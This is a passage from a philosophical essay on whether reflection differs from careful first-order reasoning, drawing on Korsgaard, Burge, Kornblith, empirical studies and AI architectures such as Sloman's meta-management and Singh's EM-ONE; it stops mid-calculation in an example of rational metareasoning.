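Brink also worries that Boyle's account could leave a person with too many selves. Boyle argues that people hold their beliefs together as parts of one point of view, which gives them a basis for saying "I". But if seeing and wanting each have their own point of view, it is unclear what makes the person who wants to solve the puzzle the same "I" as the person who believes the premises. Brink thinks Kant has a better answer, because for Kant self-consciousness belongs to all thinking about objects and not just to one kind of mental state. Kraus (2024), in *Pre-reflective Self-Consciousness as the Form of Reflexivity*,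 likewise finds Sartre's pre-reflective awareness already in Kant.

### Additive and transformative accounts

Boyle (2016), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, contrasts his transformative view with additive theories. Additive theories first explain perception and desire without mentioning reflection. They then introduce reflection as an independent capacity that monitors and regulates what perception and desire produce but doesn't change how either works. On the transformative view, the capacity to reflect changes perception and desire too.

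Boyle raises two problems for additive theories and compares them with problems for Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances. The first is how reflection could interact in the right way with capacities that work independently of it. The second is why people who reflect should think of the creature whose perceptions and desires they oversee as "I" rather than "it".

This second problem is more serious for some thoughts than for others. Cara treats "ten cents" a bit like an "it". She finds herself drawn to the answer and looks for the cause, as she might with a craving. Ben doesn't treat his algebra that way, and it would be odd to describe him as watching a process in himself produce "five cents" and then approving it. So an additive theory may describe some intuitions fairly well but is less convincing about deliberate reasoning.

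*Understanding baseless self knowledge* points out that Boyle's own theory has an additive element, because reflection is an accomplishment on top of pre-reflective awareness. Even if Ben and Cara were self-conscious from the start, Cara did something extra when she questioned her answer. A transformative theorist still has to say whether she did this by ordinary slow thinking or in some other way.

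### Children and apes

A common objection to all these views is that they require too much of reasoners. If reasoning requires thinking about what supports what, young children and other animals may not be able to reason.

Boghossian accepts that animals may not reason, but he thinks young children do. Piping plovers pretend to have a broken wing to lure predators away from their nests, but stop doing so for a particular person who keeps walking past harmlessly. Kornblith counts this as reasoning, while Boghossian thinks the bird may just be following a more complicated built-in rule. He argues that children learn to use the word "so" early, and conjectures that they grasp the idea of one thing following from another by about three or four. Adults also tell children not to jump to conclusions, which would make little sense if children had no control over their reasoning.

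The evidence from apes is harder to dismiss. In a 2004 experiment by the psychologist Josep Call, an ape saw someone put a reward behind a screen that hid two cups. The experimenter removed the screen and showed the ape that one cup was empty. Many apes immediately chose the other cup. Melis says they may have used something like "A or B, not A, so B", or just updated a mental picture of the cups. Either way, they went from what they had seen to something they hadn't. Melis suggests that a feeling of reliability could give an ape some appreciation that the conclusion follows, without any thoughts about reasons. But as Shea acknowledges, it isn't firmly established that metacognition in animals works through feelings.

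Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, make a similar argument about children. In one study they cite, children under five could justify a correct claim to know something only about 23% of the time, compared with 85% for children aged five to seven. But in another study, three- and four-year-olds could often tell which of two adults had misnamed familiar objects, and many then preferred the other adult's name for an unfamiliar object. Children may therefore start to assess evidence before they can state their reasons, although in the second study they might just have formed a negative association with the adult who made mistakes.

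Melis and Blakey explain how this ability could develop. A child looks for a toy where Sam said it was and doesn't find it. After this happens several times, she concludes that Sam is unreliable. She responds to evidence in the same way as before, but her evidence now consists of the results of her earlier responses. Learning to reflect would then gradually extend what young children already do, and wouldn't turn an unreflective mind into a different kind of mind.

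A transformative theorist can reply that gradual changes sometimes produce new kinds of ability. Children learn to count one number at a time, but a child who realises that there is no largest number can think about something that counting would never reach. This defence is reasonable, but the theorist must still explain what is different about an adult's belief that the toy is in the box, apart from the adult's ability to answer "Why do you think so?"

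The objection is stronger against Boghossian than against Sartre. A tacit belief about support seems to require a concept of support, which a very young child may not have. Pre-reflective awareness requires no such concept, so a toddler looking for a toy might have it. But the easier this awareness is to have, the less it separates humans from animals and the less reason there is to say that everyone who has it is reflecting.

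### Conscious thought and reflective thought

Higher-order theories of consciousness might seem to show that Ben was reflecting after all. On the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, a thought is conscious when the person also has a suitable thought about having it. Ben's thought that the bat costs a dollar more would be conscious because he also thinks something like "I am thinking that the bat costs a dollar more". This higher-order thought is usually unconscious, so it doesn't need a third thought about it.

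Sartre rejected explanations of this kind. He argued that if one thought had to become conscious through another, then either the other thought would need a third, and so on, or consciousness would depend on something unconscious, which he found absurd. He thought that our awareness of a thought belongs to that thought and doesn't represent it as an object. Rosenthal accepts the second option and sees no reason why an unconscious thought couldn't make another one conscious.

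Neither theory implies that conscious thinking is reflective. For Sartre, reflection is a further act that turns a thought into an object. For Rosenthal, people notice their own thoughts only when the higher-order thought is also conscious, which it usually isn't. Even then, a person might think "I am working out the price of a ball" without asking whether their reasoning is any good.

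## Stepping back from a belief: what reflection is said to add, and whether it does

Unlike Ben, Cara asked whether she had a good reason for her answer. Several philosophers think the ability to ask this gives creatures something that careful thought about the bat-and-ball problem never could, but they disagree about what it is.

### Distance from an impulse

The best-known answer comes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*. An animal's attention, she argues, is fixed on the world, and it automatically believes what it perceives and pursues what it wants. People can also turn their attention to the perception or desire itself. Once they do, it no longer moves them automatically, and they have to ask whether it is a reason to believe or act. She thinks reasons come from this questioning, and that to call something a reason is to say that the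 impulse behind it survives the questioning.

She doesn't think that people see into their own minds with any special certainty. She also says that reflection has authority over us, but not irresistible power. Someone can decide on reflection to stop drinking, then have another drink and still think that they ought to have stopped.

Korsgaard gives the example of a lawyer whose client has made a new will in favour of a worthless nephew. If the lawyer secretly suppressed it, the money would go to medical research. The lawyer disapproves of the idea, but she has read David Hume and accepts his explanation that people disapprove of unjust acts because such acts generally damage the system of justice. Suppressing this will wouldn't damage that system, since nobody would find out. So she begins to doubt that her disapproval is a reason to leave the will alone.

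If the lawyer could think only about the world, she could still deliberate for hours about the research, the nephew and the risk of getting caught. Her disapproval would affect her decision, but she couldn't ask whether it should. On Korsgaard's account, slow first-order thought doesn't allow that question. It does allow some distance, since decoupling is enough for Ben to hold off "ten cents" while he checks the total. But as long as he thinks only about prices, he can't ask whether his attraction to an answer counts in its favour.

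In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a reply to Korsgaard, Thomas Nagel asks why a person who notices an impulse has to decide anything about it. Not everything people notice about themselves calls for a decision, since they can't decide whether to be mortal, for example. Perhaps beliefs are different because it is hard to go on believing something after concluding that there is no reason to, though people with phobias sometimes do.

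### An immediate reason to change one's mind

Tyler Burge describes what he calls critical reasoning, in which people recognise and evaluate their reasons as reasons. Suppose Cara judges Ann's belief about the ball unreasonable. Cara may have a reason to argue with Ann, but Cara's judgment doesn't by itself give Ann a reason to change her mind. When Cara judges one of her own beliefs unreasonable, that judgment immediately gives her a reason to change it.

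A purely first-order thinker could still change its mind. Ben would drop "ten cents" as soon as he saw that the pair would cost $1.20, because that shows the answer is false. But he could not go from thinking "I have no good reason to believe this" to giving the belief up.

Burge uses this to argue that people have a special kind of self-knowledge. If Cara knew her own beliefs only as an observer, she could ask why a fault in *that* person's belief should matter to her. He therefore thinks that some of our judgments about our own minds must be more secure than perception. *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* explains that, in his view, these judgments must be immune to brute error, which is error that occurs when nothing is wrong with the thinker. Perception is open to such error, since a convincing wax apple can fool someone with perfect eyesight.

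However, critical reasoning requires people to know why they believe something, not just that they believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* raises the worry that people learn too little about their reasons from the self-knowledge in Burge's safest examples. If I think "I am thinking that water is wet", I can't be wrong, but I haven't learned anything about what my belief is based on. Byrd also asks in a blog post whether critical reasoners control their attitudes or only feel that they do. Given what she believed about herself, the student who blamed her dislike of a teacher on his accent had an immediate reason to revise her opinion, but she would have been correcting for the wrong cause.

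### Taking sides among one's desires

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will describes two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt calls this preference about his own desires a second-order volition. If he takes the drug, he feels that a force other than himself made him do it. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

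A wanton can be clever, and can think long and carefully about how to get what he wants. But when his desires conflict, the stronger one moves him, and he does not care which one that is.

Korsgaard borrows the term "wanton" but doubts that an adult human could be one. She argues that someone who acts on every passing desire must be treating the desire of the moment as a reason, and so has a principle. This seems too strong, because a man who absent-mindedly eats another biscuit isn't obviously acting on a principle.

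Frankfurt's account is also hard to transfer to belief. Cara disowns "ten cents" because nothing supports it, not because she would prefer to be moved by a different belief.

### Holding oneself to a rule

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit write more directly about belief in *The Self-Regulating Mind* (2002). On their account, a dog may be very good at adjusting its beliefs to what it sees and hears, but it can't try to get better at this. People can, because language lets them put a belief into words, consider a rule it should meet, such as consistency with their other beliefs, and check whether it does.

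For example, a man might believe that his train leaves at six, that the station is an hour away, and that he can set off at half past five. If he happens to consider all three together, he will notice the problem just by thinking about trains, but he may never do that. Someone who knows that beliefs ought to be consistent can go looking for conflicts before they cause trouble. With only slow first-order thought, a person could resolve a conflict that turned up, but couldn't set out to make their beliefs consistent.

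The checking itself may involve very little reflection. To see whether the three claims about the train can all be true, the man has to think about the claims, just as the juror has to think about whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict. The man needs to think about himself only to work out which claims he accepts.

### Approval without end

In his 2012 book *On Reflection*, Kornblith argues that philosophers expect far too much of the second look. One of his targets is Laurence BonJour, who imagined a reliable clairvoyant called Norman. Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from his power, but he has no evidence that he has any such power. BonJour thought that Norman's belief was unjustified because Norman had neglected a duty to reflect on it critically. Smithies discusses Kornblith's reply, which goes like this:

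1. Suppose that a belief is justified only if the person has reflected on it and approved it.
2. The approval is itself a belief, namely that the original belief is well founded.
3. An unjustified approval couldn't justify anything.
4. So the person must reflect on the approval and approve that too, and then approve the new approval, and so on.
5. Nobody can finish this, so nobody is justified in believing anything.

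Kornblith applies the same argument to freedom and to reasons, as Tweedt explains. If a desire might be alien to a person until they endorse it, then the desire behind the endorsement might be alien too. Endorsement also isn't enough for freedom, since some people with mental disorders endorse the desires that are destroying them. And if an impulse becomes a reason by meeting the standards that a person applies on reflection, we can ask whether the person should have those standards.

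Korsgaard raises this problem herself. Once the lawyer in her example has set aside her disapproval, she may feel inclined to do whatever is most useful, but she can also ask whether that inclination is a reason. Korsgaard answers that the questioning ends with the person's view of who she is. The lawyer might refuse to suppress the will because she couldn't live with herself as a lawyer. She can then question whether being a lawyer matters. But Korsgaard thinks she can't consistently deny that it matters to be human, a creature that needs reasons, because she would then have no reason to do anything. Even if this is right, it seems to show only that she can't avoid valuing her humanity, not that she is correct to value it.

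The regress doesn't threaten every account. Burge describes what follows when people judge a belief unreasonable, and McGeer and Pettit describe a power to check beliefs. All three can accept that a belief may be perfectly good even if nobody has approved it.

Those who want a closer connection between reflection and justification can weaken the requirement. *On Reflection, by Hilary Kornblith* (Chudnoff, 2015) distinguishes three ways a belief can relate to reflection. *Reflective scrutiny* is the process of checking the belief. *Reflective endorsement* is the state of believing, for good reasons, that it is well founded. *Reflective standing* requires only that the person has good reasons to believe this, whether or not they do. If you see your hand and believe that it is there, seeing it also gives you good reason to think your belief is well founded, even if you have never considered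 the matter. Requiring reflective standing doesn't start Kornblith's regress, because people can have good reasons for any number of beliefs they never form.

Smithies similarly proposes that a belief is justified if it could survive ideally rational reflection by someone with the same evidence. A toddler's belief that there is a dog in the garden can pass this test even though the toddler can't carry it out. Norman's belief fails, because an ideally rational Norman would realise that he had no reason to trust it. Smithies admits that the definition is partly circular, since ideally rational reflection is itself justified reflection. That is acceptable for someone who only wants to say how justification and reflection are connected, but it wouldn't help Korsgaard, who wants reflection to explain where reasons come from. She also couldn't solve the problem by imagining that people reflect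 for longer, because they might keep applying bad standards.

Chudnoff and Smithies answer the regress, but their answer has a drawback. Ben's belief that the ball costs five cents would survive ideal reflection just as well as Cara's, so if all that matters is whether a belief would survive it, Ben loses nothing by not reflecting.

Shah and Vavova (2014), in *Kornblith, Hilary. On Reflection*, suggest a different way out of the regress. They distinguish asking "What do I believe?" from asking "What should I believe?" When Cara asks what she should believe about the ball, she normally comes to believe that it costs five cents in the act of concluding that she should. There is only one belief, and no separate approval that would itself need approving. This resembles Moran's account of how people make up their minds. Here too, Cara answers the question by thinking about the ball, so the kind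 of reflection that escapes the regress looks a lot like Ben's algebra.

### Deliberating for a reason

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, in *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons* (2012), direct a regress at deliberation of every kind. It is tempting to think that people act for reasons because they can first deliberate about what to do. Arpaly and Schroeder's argument against this is roughly as follows:

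1. Deliberating is something that people do.
2. They can do it for good or bad reasons. Someone might think over a job offer because the decision matters, or to put off an unpleasant phone call.
3. If acting for a reason always required deliberation, they would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to deliberate about *that*.
4. So people must be able to do some things for reasons without deliberating, and deliberation can't be the source of this ability.

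They see deliberation as a tool for improving an ability people already have, much as a notebook helps someone who can already remember things.

Galen Strawson's claim that thoughts simply come to us doesn't undermine the first step, because even he accepts that people act when they set themselves to think about a problem, and the argument requires no more than that. Defenders of the transformative view can give a better reply, that acting for reasons depends on being *able* to reflect, not on reflecting beforehand. Arpaly and Schroeder's argument doesn't rule this out, but the defenders still have to explain how an ability makes a difference when nobody is using it.

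The argument applies to Ben's algebra as much as to Cara's self-questioning, since Ben also had a reason to start. It therefore doesn't support the idea that reflection is less fundamental than slow thought. Both depend on a prior ability to respond to reasons.

### Whether looking inward makes people more accurate

Kornblith's other main objection is that reflection often leaves people no more accurate and only gives them the impression that they have checked. Chudnoff breaks this argument into three steps: reflecting on a belief improves it only if doing so makes it more reliable; reflection is reliable only if people can reliably identify the reasons for which they hold their beliefs; and psychology shows that they can't.

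Kornblith relies partly on Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, in which shoppers favoured the right-hand pair but denied that its position had mattered. The experiment shows that people can miss the cause of a judgment. A shopper who reflected on her choice would probably have thought about the knit and the workmanship and become surer that she had chosen well, but this is a guess, because Nisbett and Wilson didn't compare people's confidence before and after reflection.

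Research on motivated reasoning provides better evidence for that part of the objection. Ambardekar summarises it as showing that people more easily remember and accept evidence that favours what they already believe, and that they search for new evidence in a biased way. He adds that it is irrational to believe something while also believing that one has no good evidence for it. This puts pressure on people to make their beliefs consistent, but they can do so by changing the wrong belief. A man who expects a promotion and doubts his evidence for it can remove the conflict either by lowering his expectations or by raising his opinion of the evidence.

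Smithies replies that reflection can work when people do it well. The shoppers couldn't have discovered the effect of position by reflecting, but they could have realised that they had no reason to think the right-hand pair was better. He also cites experiments in which reflection helped. People did better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when they had to state a reason for each move. In another study, deliberation counteracted people's tendency to favour a single identified victim when giving to charity. These are real benefits, but someone who explains a move in the puzzle is thinking about the puzzle rather than about their own reasoning.

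Several other defences of reflection have the same problem. *The Cognitive Philosophy of Reflection* (Stephens and Tjøstheim, 2020) widens the term to include Type 2 processing, working memory and memory for past events. On this definition, planning, mental simulation and learning explicit rules all count as reflection, and they surely improve people's judgment. But Ben can do all of these. Kornblith had already warned against this usage, writing that "not all of the beliefs produced by System 2 are second-order."

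Stephens and Tjøstheim argue that reflection adds reliability even in Kornblith's narrow sense. Once out of a difficult situation, people can replay what happened, imagine acting differently and prepare for next time. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, they can test their first answer by setting up an equation, which Stephens and Tjøstheim describe as a second-order process. The equation does test the answer, but people setting it up are thinking about prices rather than their own reasoning, just as someone who imagines taking a different route to work is thinking about roads. These examples therefore blur the distinction between reflection and slow thought and don't show what reflection adds.

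Ambardekar argues that people can improve a belief without knowing why they hold it. He imagines a detective who suspects a butler because of racial prejudice. When this detective asks himself what his reasons are, he thinks of some circumstantial evidence and feels reassured. Another detective, who has no more insight into his own motives, asks whether the butler did it and goes through all the evidence afresh. He discovers that a businessman planted some of it to frame the butler, and so corrects his belief without finding out why he held it.

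This is a good answer to Kornblith. Ambardekar counts the successful detective's reasoning as reflection because his definition includes reasoning about what the evidence supports. In the narrower sense used here, though, it was the unsuccessful detective who reflected, while the successful one mostly did what Ben does.

Shah and Vavova say that their preferred kind of reflection isn't open to Kornblith's objection, because people who ask what to believe now are settling what their reasons are. The shoppers were reporting their past reasons, which they may have got wrong. Shah and Vavova consider a nervous flyer who has seen the statistics, concludes that flying is safe, and then grips a stranger's hand at take-off. They think the flyer believes both that flying is safe and that it is dangerous, and that reflection produced the first belief but failed to remove the second. This may be right,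 but it guarantees only that people believe what they conclude, and Kornblith's complaint was that their conclusions are often false.

### What only a second look can find

At least one kind of error is likely to remain after more first-order thought. Suppose a doctor at the end of a twenty-hour shift calculates a dose, checks it three times and gets the same answer each time. If she is too tired to notice a misplaced decimal point, a fourth check may not help. But if she thinks "I'm exhausted, and exhausted people make mistakes like this", she has a reason to ask a colleague to check the dose.

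Her thought is about her own thinking, and it makes the patient safer. She doesn't need to know what caused any particular belief, so the stocking experiment doesn't count against it. She also doesn't need special access to her own mind. She would reach the same conclusion about a colleague who had worked the same shift, and a colleague might reach it about her sooner. We would expect this on the same-process view.

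The example also helps answer Tweedt's objection that Kornblith seems to rely on what he criticises, since his book itself reflects on our beliefs and he expects it to make them more accurate. As Shah and Vavova point out, readers can assess experiments on how people think without examining their own minds in the first person. Kornblith can consistently recommend that people treat themselves as one more fallible source of information, because what he objects to is trusting that first-person examination.

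### Other people's objections

If the problem is that people judge their own beliefs too leniently, reflecting with others might help. Ambardekar argues that Kornblith's evidence concerns people who reflect alone and doesn't show that reflecting with others is unreliable. People encounter more disagreement when they reflect together, and they find it harder to ignore.

Trouche and colleagues (2016) tricked participants into thinking that some of their own arguments came from someone else. More than half of those who fell for the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid. So people can find flaws in their own reasoning, but they seem to find them more easily when they think it is someone else's. This casts some doubt on the idea that stepping back gives people enough distance from their own impulses.

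Groups can also do much better than individuals on reflection tests. In one question, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and people have to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people say 100. According to figures that Ambardekar cites, 83% of people working alone get at least one of three such questions wrong and about a third get all three wrong, while nobody in groups of three or more gets any wrong.

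A perfect record is surprising because, if 17% of people can answer all three questions alone, a random group of three has about a 43% chance (1 − 0.83³) of including at least one of them. The other groups would have to combine right answers from different members or work out something that none of them knew. Ambardekar cites evidence that groups sometimes reach a right answer that no member had at the start. But he takes the figures from a popular book, and the true effect may well be smaller.

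Discussing a disagreement about arithmetic or geography usually leads someone to change their mind, but discussing politics or religion sometimes makes people more entrenched. Ambardekar suggests that discussion works best when opinions differ moderately. He argues only that Kornblith hasn't shown social reflection to be unreliable overall, not that it is reliable.

Much of this discussion would again be first-order, since people who argue about widgets are talking about machines. Still, someone who hears "You've assumed that more machines need more time" has to consider what they assumed. Other people can prompt the second look and supply a diagnosis that the person wouldn't have found alone.

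### Why reflection helps some people and misleads others

Byrd (2022), in *Bounded Reflectivism and Epistemic Identity*, defends bounded reflectivism, a middle position between Kornblith and reflection's admirers. On this view, reflection is a tool, and whether it improves people's reasoning depends on what they use it for. Byrd imagines a diner who stops to think on two occasions, minutes apart. The first time, the diner recalculates a tip, sees that it was too small and adds some money. The second time, a friend has mentioned a scandal in the diner's political party, and the diner produces one excuse after another.

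The evidence Byrd collects is similarly mixed. In two studies with more than 800 participants, people with higher scores on reflection tests were better at recognising fake news, with correlations of about 0.3 in size. Other studies found that people were more likely to believe false claims after seeing them repeatedly, and high scorers were as susceptible as everyone else (the correlation was −0.01). Dan Kahan told participants that open-minded people who accept climate change do better on a reflection test. People on the left then rated the test more valid and people on the right rated it less valid, and this difference was larger among those who had scored well on it.

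Byrd explains results like Kahan's by what he calls epistemic identity, treating certain beliefs as part of who one is. In his model, people who reflect start by looking for alternatives to their initial answer. They can compare the options if they find several, but are likely to rationalise an answer if it is the only one they consider. A threat to their identity can affect both how many options they consider and how fairly they compare them.

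This is plausible, but we can't tell from the test scores whether the second look was responsible. The scores don't distinguish people like Ben from people like Cara, and the correlations might reflect general ability or knowledge. A study by Bago, Rand and Pennycook is more informative because people reconsidered their own first judgments of news stories. They became better at telling true stories from false ones, but they still rated stories that suited their politics as more accurate. Even in this study, people may have been thinking about the news and not about themselves.

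Byrd recommends that people who disagree appeal to an identity they share, for instance by asking what they should think *as scientists*. He cites an experiment in which researchers threatened Republicans' party identity and then told them that most Republicans accepted global warming. These participants endorsed climate change more than those who were only asked to be even-handed. The effect was very small, a tenth of a standard deviation.

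Reflection therefore doesn't seem to be generally more reliable than careful first-order thought. It helps when the fault lies in the thinker and the thinker has good information about that kind of fault. It can do harm when people already have an answer they want to keep.

### Answering for what one believes

Reflection may matter for more than accuracy. Smithies agrees with Kornblith that reflection doesn't guarantee reliability, but argues that people couldn't be responsible for their beliefs without the capacity for it. If a neighbour's dog digs up your flowers, you blame the neighbour. The dog may have responded sensibly to its situation, but it can't understand a demand to behave differently. To blame or resent someone is to make such a demand, so these attitudes are appropriate only towards someone who can understand the relevant standards and use them to regulate what they believe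 and do. Smithies thinks that this ability requires the capacity for reflection. Burge had argued similarly that a fully responsible thinker needs the concept *I*, because it has to recognise that the standards apply to its own thinking.

Kornblith could reply that people are responsible because they respond to reasons, with no need for reflection. But he also thinks that animals respond to reasons, so he would have to explain why we don't hold dogs responsible. He might say that people respond to a much wider range of reasons, including other people's criticisms. That would help, but responding to criticism requires reflection. If a friend tells Ben "You had no business concluding that", Ben can take it as a criticism only if he understands that *he* drew the conclusion and could have done better.

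Children gradually learn to justify what they say, and adults hold them to gradually higher standards. A critic might therefore say that Smithies's argument makes responsibility begin too suddenly. But the argument is compatible with a gradual start if the capacity for reflection also comes in degrees, as the evidence on children suggests.

So the case for a difference in responsibility is stronger than the case for a difference in reliability. But responsibility depends on having the capacity to reflect, not on using it. Ann, Ben and Cara all have that capacity, so all three are answerable for what they said about the ball. If we blame Ann for being careless, it is because she could have checked her answer by adding up the prices.

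## Machine designs that separate deliberation from reflection

We can't observe whether Cara questioned her answer with the same mental machinery that Ben used for his algebra. People who build artificial agents have to choose whether reflection and deliberation share machinery, because they decide what information a reflective part receives, what it does with it and what it can change. A working machine can show that a design is possible, though not that human minds share it. Building one also exposes steps that a verbal theory can leave out.

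### Sloman's layers

Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, suggests that human minds combine three kinds of control, which he calls reactive, deliberative and meta-management.

A reactive system responds as soon as something triggers it. Insects may work entirely like this. Such a system can't set out several possible actions and compare them before acting, so it fails in situations for which it has no ready response.

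A deliberative system can build new plans in a temporary memory and evaluate them there, which is safer than trying them out. But if a plan has five steps and each step has ten options, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible plans. They all pass through the same general-purpose memory, so deliberation has limits that dedicated reactive circuits don't. People get around this by practising. An experienced driver can change gear while planning a holiday, whereas a learner has to deliberate about each change.

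Meta-management monitors and controls deliberation. It receives records of the problems deliberation has worked on and the decisions it has reached, and evaluates them against long-term objectives, such as keeping goals from interfering with each other and not wasting time on problems that turn out to be insoluble. It can then change how the agent deliberates, for instance by replacing a slow strategy with a faster one. This is Nelson and Narens's loop of monitoring and control, with deliberation at the object level.

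Sloman accepts that meta-management may have a lot in common with deliberation. He separates them because an animal or machine could deliberate without monitoring its deliberation, and he conjectures that many animals do. If he is right, this supports the separate-level view but doesn't settle the matter, because an animal might have all the machinery it needs for monitoring and lack only the concepts for thinking about its own plans as plans.

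He also considers whether meta-management would need a further system to manage it, and that system another, without end. He answers that meta-management can monitor itself, so the agent needs no new kind of system. But it can't monitor everything. Some processes may have to run too fast for detailed inspection, and meta-management would then get only a simplified and possibly misleading summary of them. He compares this to the position of senior managers in a large organisation.

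Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, treats introspection as a kind of perception that can go wrong like any other. In his view, people are infallible about how things seem to them only in the trivial sense that a voltmeter can't be mistaken about what voltage it reports.

The 2008 paper also bears on whether Ben has to think about his own supposing. To represent a neighbour's belief that there are fairies in his garden, you have to store the information about fairies in a way that stops you from acting as if it were true. Sloman calls this encapsulation, and points out that an agent would also need it to plan and to explain past events, even if there were no other minds. The same mechanism, or a similar one, could then be used to represent beliefs, including the agent's own. On this design, decoupling doesn't depend on metarepresentation, but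 an agent that can decouple already has much of what metarepresentation requires.

### Alarms, labels and monitors without a top

Sloman (1998), in *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management*, adds one or more global alarm systems to the three layers. An alarm uses fast and possibly crude pattern-matching to recognise an urgent situation, and can then redirect the whole agent. Like De Neys's conflict between intuitions, it can interrupt what the agent is doing without deliberating first. Some alarms are false, and one job of meta-management is to learn when to ignore them.

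Designers don't all use the names of these layers consistently. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, reports meeting researchers who called a neural network "deliberative" because its most active unit suppressed the others and so selected an action. He calls that proto-deliberative, and reserves "deliberative" for systems that can construct and compare plans with several steps. The two may be hard to tell apart from outside, because a well-trained network can produce behaviour that another system would have to work out. The term "reflective" is similarly uninformative unless we know what the reflective layer receives and what it can alter.

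Meta-management can also work without a top-level supervisor. In her doctoral research, Catriona Kennedy designed a security system in which several monitors watch the main program and one another. After training, each monitor can detect abnormal behaviour in the program, in another monitor or in itself, and can repair the damage by restoring the original code. An intruder would have to disable all the monitors at once to escape detection. Mutual monitoring also avoids the need for an endless series of supervisors. However, the monitors compare behaviour with what was normal during training, so they would not flag a program that had always reasoned badly.

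### The psychologist's objection

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, divided the mind more finely, into six levels. *Levels of Mental Activities* (Minsky, 2005) illustrates them with a woman called Joan, who is crossing a street on her way to deliver a report. She hears a sound and turns her head, an instinctive reaction. Her response to the oncoming car is partly a learned reaction. She deliberates about whether to cross or retreat, and sprints across. Later she reflects on that decision. In self-reflection, she thinks about herself as well as her thoughts, and judges that she was reckless to risk injury to save a little time. Finally, in self-conscious reflection, she wonders what her friends would have thought of her.

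Joan's reflection is similar to Cara's. She recalls judging that arriving late would be worse than the small risk of being hit. But her injured knee made the risk larger, so she had weighed the two wrongly. Minsky thinks this sort of reflection uses one level's descriptions of what lower levels have recently done. It should detect wrong predictions, plans that met obstacles and failures to find the knowledge a problem required.

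Minsky often presents objections through imaginary speakers. Here a psychologist expresses the same-process view, objecting that reflecting on recent thoughts is "just deliberating about your deliberations" and that all the levels above the lowest seem to use the same techniques.

Minsky agrees that the boundaries are indistinct. Even simple deliberation may include thoughts such as "I have already spent too much time on it", which concern the thinker's own use of time. Earlier in the chapter, he suggests that adding a reflective layer could be so powerful because it could reuse some of the processes that already handle events in the outside world.

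An imaginary philosopher then asks why anyone should distinguish levels that blur into one another. Minsky replies that psychology has suffered from looking for theories as simple as those of physics, and that an incomplete theory should leave room for later additions. He compares the levels to the seven seas, which geologists, ecologists and politicians divide in different ways for different purposes.

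This is a reasonable defence of a working vocabulary, but it concedes almost all of the psychologist's point. If the levels are divisions that suit a theorist's purposes, they can't also be evidence that reflection is a separate process. Minsky does mention two features that might distinguish reflection. It works from partial records, because a system that tried to describe all its own details as they happened would fail, and people turn to it mostly when their usual methods fail. But neither feature requires a new technique for thinking. Joan also had only partial information about the car, and people often start deliberating about the world because a habit has failed.

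### Two robots build a table

Singh turned part of the six-level model into a program in *EM-ONE* (2005), a doctoral thesis that Minsky supervised. The program controls two simulated one-armed robots, Green and Pink, in a world of sticks and boards. Its knowledge consists of short narratives, such as one in which a robot attaches a stick to a board. Procedures called critics look for problems and use the narratives to suggest what to do about them.

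In the main demonstration, Green has the goal of completing a half-built table:

1. One narrative equates a table with a board that has four sticks attached. Two are already in place, and another narrative suggests attaching the next one.
2. Deliberative critics generate possible results. In one the stick stays on, and in another Pink comes and takes it off. The program rejects the second possibility because Pink is far away, so Green tries to attach the stick.
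3. The attempt fails, contradicting the prediction that had justified it. This mismatch activates a reflective critic.
4. The reflective critic searches a trace, a stored record of which critics called which others and what each of them added. It finds that none of the critics behind the prediction had used a narrative in which a stick has to fit beneath the board.
5. It changes the procedure that assesses predictions, so that the procedure will check for this requirement in future. When Green deliberates again, the program rejects the action.

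Green then calls for help. Pink turns round, sees Green holding a stick and has two equally good explanations, that Green is building the table or taking it apart. By chance the program picks the wrong one, and Pink starts to remove a leg. Green says "No!", and a reflective critic traces the misunderstanding to an earlier assumption that Pink would work out the plan, although Pink hadn't seen the first attempt. Green tries again in full view. This time Pink lifts the board and Green attaches the leg.

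Green's reflective critic does roughly what Cara did. It looks for the source of an earlier conclusion, finds a fault there and corrects for it. It has better evidence than she did, because it reads a record of the reasoning, whereas she may have had to infer hers. But it could easily misdiagnose a failure. The rule that Singh printed applies when an action failed and the program had overlooked a relevant requirement, even if that requirement was met. The simulated arms sometimes bumped into things by accident. If an accidental bump had caused this failure, the critic would still have attributed it to the lack of space. An accurate record of one's reasoning shows what one failed to consider, but not whether that caused the failure.

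Singh's deliberative critics work on hypotheses about sticks and robots, while the reflective critics work on the trace and can rewrite other procedures. But he wrote both kinds in the same language, as procedures that match patterns, and the same underlying program runs them. So reflection can have its own function, as the separate-level view requires, and still use the general machinery that the same-process view describes. Deleting the trace would stop Green from reflecting without harming its deliberation, so evidence that people can lose one ability and keep the other would not prove that the two have different machinery.

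EM-ONE is a limited test of whether reflection helps. Singh built only three of the six layers and wrote the critics and narratives by hand for this story. The program ran the ten scenes separately, and Singh supplied the starting conditions for each one and passed the chosen actions to the simulator. Some critics worked in several scenes, which is a small sign of generality. Singh suggests measuring how much the robots improve when the upper layers are switched on. That would be the right experiment, but the thesis doesn't report one.

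### Whether another step is worth its cost

Green's critics reflect after something has gone wrong. A system can also control its thinking in advance, by estimating whether more of it would pay. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea, known as rational metareasoning, around 1990. They treated each computation as an action with costs and benefits:

value of a computation = expected value of the best action after it − value of the best action now − cost of the computation.

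Suppose a delivery robot has found a route worth 0.70, on a scale where a perfect route is worth 1.00. One more step of searching would cost 0.05 in lost time. It has a 20% chance of finding a route worth 1.00, and otherwise the robot keeps the route it has. The expected value of the best route after the search is

0.20 × 1.00 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.76.

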